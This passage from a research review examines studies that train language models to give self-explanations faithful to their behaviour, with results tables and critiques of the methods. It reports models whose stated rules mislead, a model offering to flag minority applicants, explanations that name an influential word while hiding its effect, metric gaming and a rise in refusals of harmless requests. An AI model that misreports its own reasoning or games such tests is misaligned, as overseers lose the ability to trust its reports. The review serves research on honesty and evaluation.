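| What Self-CTRL trained | Refused when the rule implied refusal, % | Simulatability gain, % |
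|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | −9 |
| Explanations | 92 | 81 |
| Both | 91 | 66 |
| Behaviour | 62 | −29 |

Without a rule, Gemini predicted the explanation-trained model's responses correctly 73 per cent of the time. A gain of 81 per cent means the rule raised this to about 95 per cent, so a person who read the rule would have predicted the responses much better.

Behaviour training made the model safer. On HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 per cent. The researchers call this a small shift, though many users would notice it. But the rules stayed vague and didn't help Gemini. Fitting the rules may not have been essential to the change in behaviour, since training that judged responses without any rule did slightly better on the refusal test.

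### Rules that fit because they claim little

The printed examples show how explanation training brought the model's stated rules closer to its behaviour. In one, a user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements for signs of "cultural fit" and flag minority candidates who might struggle with the university's traditional values. The untrained model said it would not promote discrimination, then offered to do the analysis. After explanation training, it still asked for the statements, but its rule now excluded only things like suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the addresses of public figures. The share of jurors who agreed that the rule matched the behaviour rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

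Something similar happened with requests about the model's identity and human control over AI. The new rule excluded instructions for hacking credit card systems and descriptions of suicide methods, which have nothing to do with the topic. This rule is probably true and more honest than the old one, but it fits the model's behaviour mainly because it excludes so little.

This may also account for much of the simulatability gain. If the model complied with most of the 400 borderline requests, a rule against only the most extreme content would predict nearly all its responses. Gemini might have predicted them as well from one fixed sentence for every topic, such as "I refuse only instructions for serious harm." Comparing the trained model's rules with a sentence like this would show how much the model had learned to report about each topic.

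Earlier versions of the training failed more obviously. The model often gave the same principle, "be safe", for every kind of request. A model could also reach perfect consistency by saying that it refuses every request and then refusing them all. To prevent these failures, the researchers asked for specific criteria, used a jury instead of one judge, and rewarded behaviour-trained models for engaging with requests that their rule allowed.

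These measures weren't enough for Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly everything from the start. Its consistency score rose, but its rules predicted its behaviour little better than before. If a model never refuses anything in the training data, a vague rule about refusals fits that data as well as a precise one.

### Training on the words that mattered

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained models to write explanations that depend on the same words of the question as the answer does. Their measure resembles CC-SHAP but calculates each word's contribution with faster methods. One, LIME, hides random sets of words and estimates each word's contribution from the changes in the output. Another, layer integrated gradients (LIG), adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from a blank text to the real one. The researchers ranked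 the words by contribution to the answer and again by contribution to the explanation, then computed the correlation between the two rankings.

For each question, the training data paired the explanation with the highest correlation, out of five sampled, with the one with the lowest. Training used *direct preference optimization*, which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.182 to 0.206, as measured with LIME. Accuracy barely changed. Training on only the preferred explanations lowered the correlation to 0.107.

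The improvement is small. Before training, the best of five explanations had an average correlation of 0.313, so sampling five and keeping the best would raise the score much more than training did, although some of that advantage must come from noise in the measure. With Qwen2.5-7B, training had almost no effect on the worst explanations and lowered the median correlation from 0.242 to 0.232.

The correlation was also unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the average correlation for right answers differed from the average for wrong ones by at most 0.011, in either direction. Raising this kind of consistency therefore gives no reason to trust the answers more.

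### Training on edits that change the answer

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) created explanations for their models to copy. They blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one whose absence most reduced the probability of the model's classification. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classes as negative, the word might be "hate". They wrote each explanation in three styles: naming the word, repeating the text with the word blanked out, and replacing the word with another, such as "love", to change the classification.

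Doi and colleagues used Tulu-2 7B and 13B, which are based on the old Llama 2. They tested each explanation by making the edit it implied and checking whether the classification changed. The share of edits that changed it rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. When the 13B model classified the sentiment of short online posts, the share rose from 14.0 to 25.5 per cent for explanations that named a word and from 30.3 to 59.5 per cent for those that replaced one.

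The explanations that Doi and colleagues had built for this task succeeded only 30.4 per cent of the time, so a success rate of 25.5 per cent is less poor than it sounds. Most posts contain no single word whose removal changes the classification, so even explanations that always identified the most influential word would fail this test in most cases.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to address omissions in explanations. They added to questions a random word or somebody's opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is C. The model earned a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an addition that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the additions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn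 the reward only half the time.

The main score is the correlation between an addition's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. It is 0 for both of those stock strategies and 1 for perfect disclosure. On new questions from the same datasets, the score for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.038 to 0.664 with opinions and from 0.048 to 0.536 with random words. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.058 to 0.607 with opinions and from 0.210 to 0.404 with random words. These improvements are much larger than those Admoni and colleagues achieved. Cheah and colleagues also found that teaching a model to predict whether an addition had changed its answer did not lead it to mention the addition in its explanations.

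However, an explanation can mention the word that changed an answer without indicating that it had any effect. In one example, the word "tutorially" had changed Llama's answer to a question about Remy, who is giving directions. The trained model explained that Remy would not worry about organizing the directions "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contained the word.

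### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

All three studies tested their models on something the training had not included. The next table gives some of the results. The scales differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and model | Difference between training and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admoni and colleagues, Llama 8B | Different question set | 0.195 | 0.216 |
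| Admoni and colleagues, Llama 8B | Trained with LIG, tested with LIME | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Doi and colleagues, Tulu-2 13B | Trained on sentiment, tested on whether one sentence follows from another | 0.177 | 0.249 |
| Cheah and colleagues, Llama 8B | Opinions, different question sets | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Cheah and colleagues, Qwen 8B | Opinions, different question sets | 0.048 | 0.691 |
| Cheah and colleagues, Llama 8B | Random words, different question sets | −0.073 | 0.070 |
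| Cheah and colleagues, Qwen 8B | Random words, different question sets | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Cheah and colleagues, Llama 8B | Trained on opinions, tested on random words | 0.048 | 0.178 |
| Cheah and colleagues, Llama 8B | Trained on random words, tested on opinions | 0.038 | 0.057 |

The gains often carried over to new questions when the test stayed the same in other respects. They mostly shrank or disappeared when the kind of influence or the way of measuring it changed. The opinions followed about 20 templates, so a model could learn to look for phrases like "my teacher believes". Random words offer no such pattern, and training on them barely helped with new question sets. (The text of the paper describes the 0.178 as a result of training on random words and testing on opinions, but its table of results has it the other way round.)

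Doi and colleagues report broader success across styles of explanation. Models trained only to name the important word often became better at blanking it out or replacing it too. But all three tests depend on finding a word that alters the classification when changed, which is very close to what the training rewarded. Only the improvement in naming the word transferred reliably to new tasks.

The results with LIG did not carry over to LIME. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20 per cent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 per cent, which is what one would expect from ranking five explanations at random. Admoni and colleagues report moderate agreement between the rankings and conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance. A developer who trained on the explanations that LIME ranks highest would, by LIG's measure, be training on an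 almost arbitrary selection.

Admoni and colleagues argue that their models did not just learn the quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved even though they trained only on rank correlation. This is weak evidence, since both measures are computed from the same calculated contributions. If LIME consistently miscalculates the contribution of a certain kind of word, the error affects both measures.

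### What an independent test would need

When developers train a model to do well on a measure, that measure tends to become less useful as a test, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Suppose that half of a model's explanations are faithful, and that 80 per cent of the faithful ones and 40 per cent of the unfaithful ones pass a consistency test. An explanation that passes has a 67 per cent chance of being faithful. If training on the test raises the pass rates to 98 and 90 per cent without making any explanation more faithful, that chance falls to 52 per cent.

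In this example, the overall pass rate rises from 60 to 94 per cent while the share of faithful explanations stays at 50 per cent. If training had also raised that share to 70 per cent, the pass rate would be 96 per cent. A developer who saw only the pass rate could hardly tell whether the explanations had become more faithful.

The training can still be useful, but the evidence that it worked has to come from a test with different weaknesses. A model trained with one attribution method should be tested with another, or with edits to the question. If the model itself served as judge during training, a model from another family should judge the test, though the two may share errors. Gemini's predictions partly provide such a test for Self-CTRL. However, Pres and colleagues chose some of their training settings by performance on a small part of the test in which Gemini wrote the requests, so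 the rise from 36 to 92 per cent is not fully independent evidence.

The test should also measure the behaviour of the trained model. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues determined which additions changed the model's answer, and they never updated those labels. Training may have changed which additions matter. The paper is unclear about whether the final scores use the old labels or new ones. If they use the old ones, the scores partly measure how well the trained model describes the model as it was before training.

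A good score should also be compared with the scores of other explanations. Substituting another model's explanations, as Mayne and colleagues did, would show how much of the score comes from general knowledge of the task. For example, Doi and colleagues' models may have learned which words usually carry sentiment rather than which words affected their own classifications. Using the same explanation for every case would show how well a stock phrase can score. The cases must include both outcomes, such as refusals and acceptances.

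The strongest test would use an influence that the experimenter had put into the model. One could train a model to favour loan applicants from a certain town, train its explanations on unrelated decisions, and then check whether it cites the town when explaining its loan decisions. The ten held-out coins come closest to this, because Pres and colleagues knew the chance of heads they had trained into the model. The developer would also have to avoid using the test to make any development choices, including when to stop training, because picking the version that scores best also fits the model to the test.
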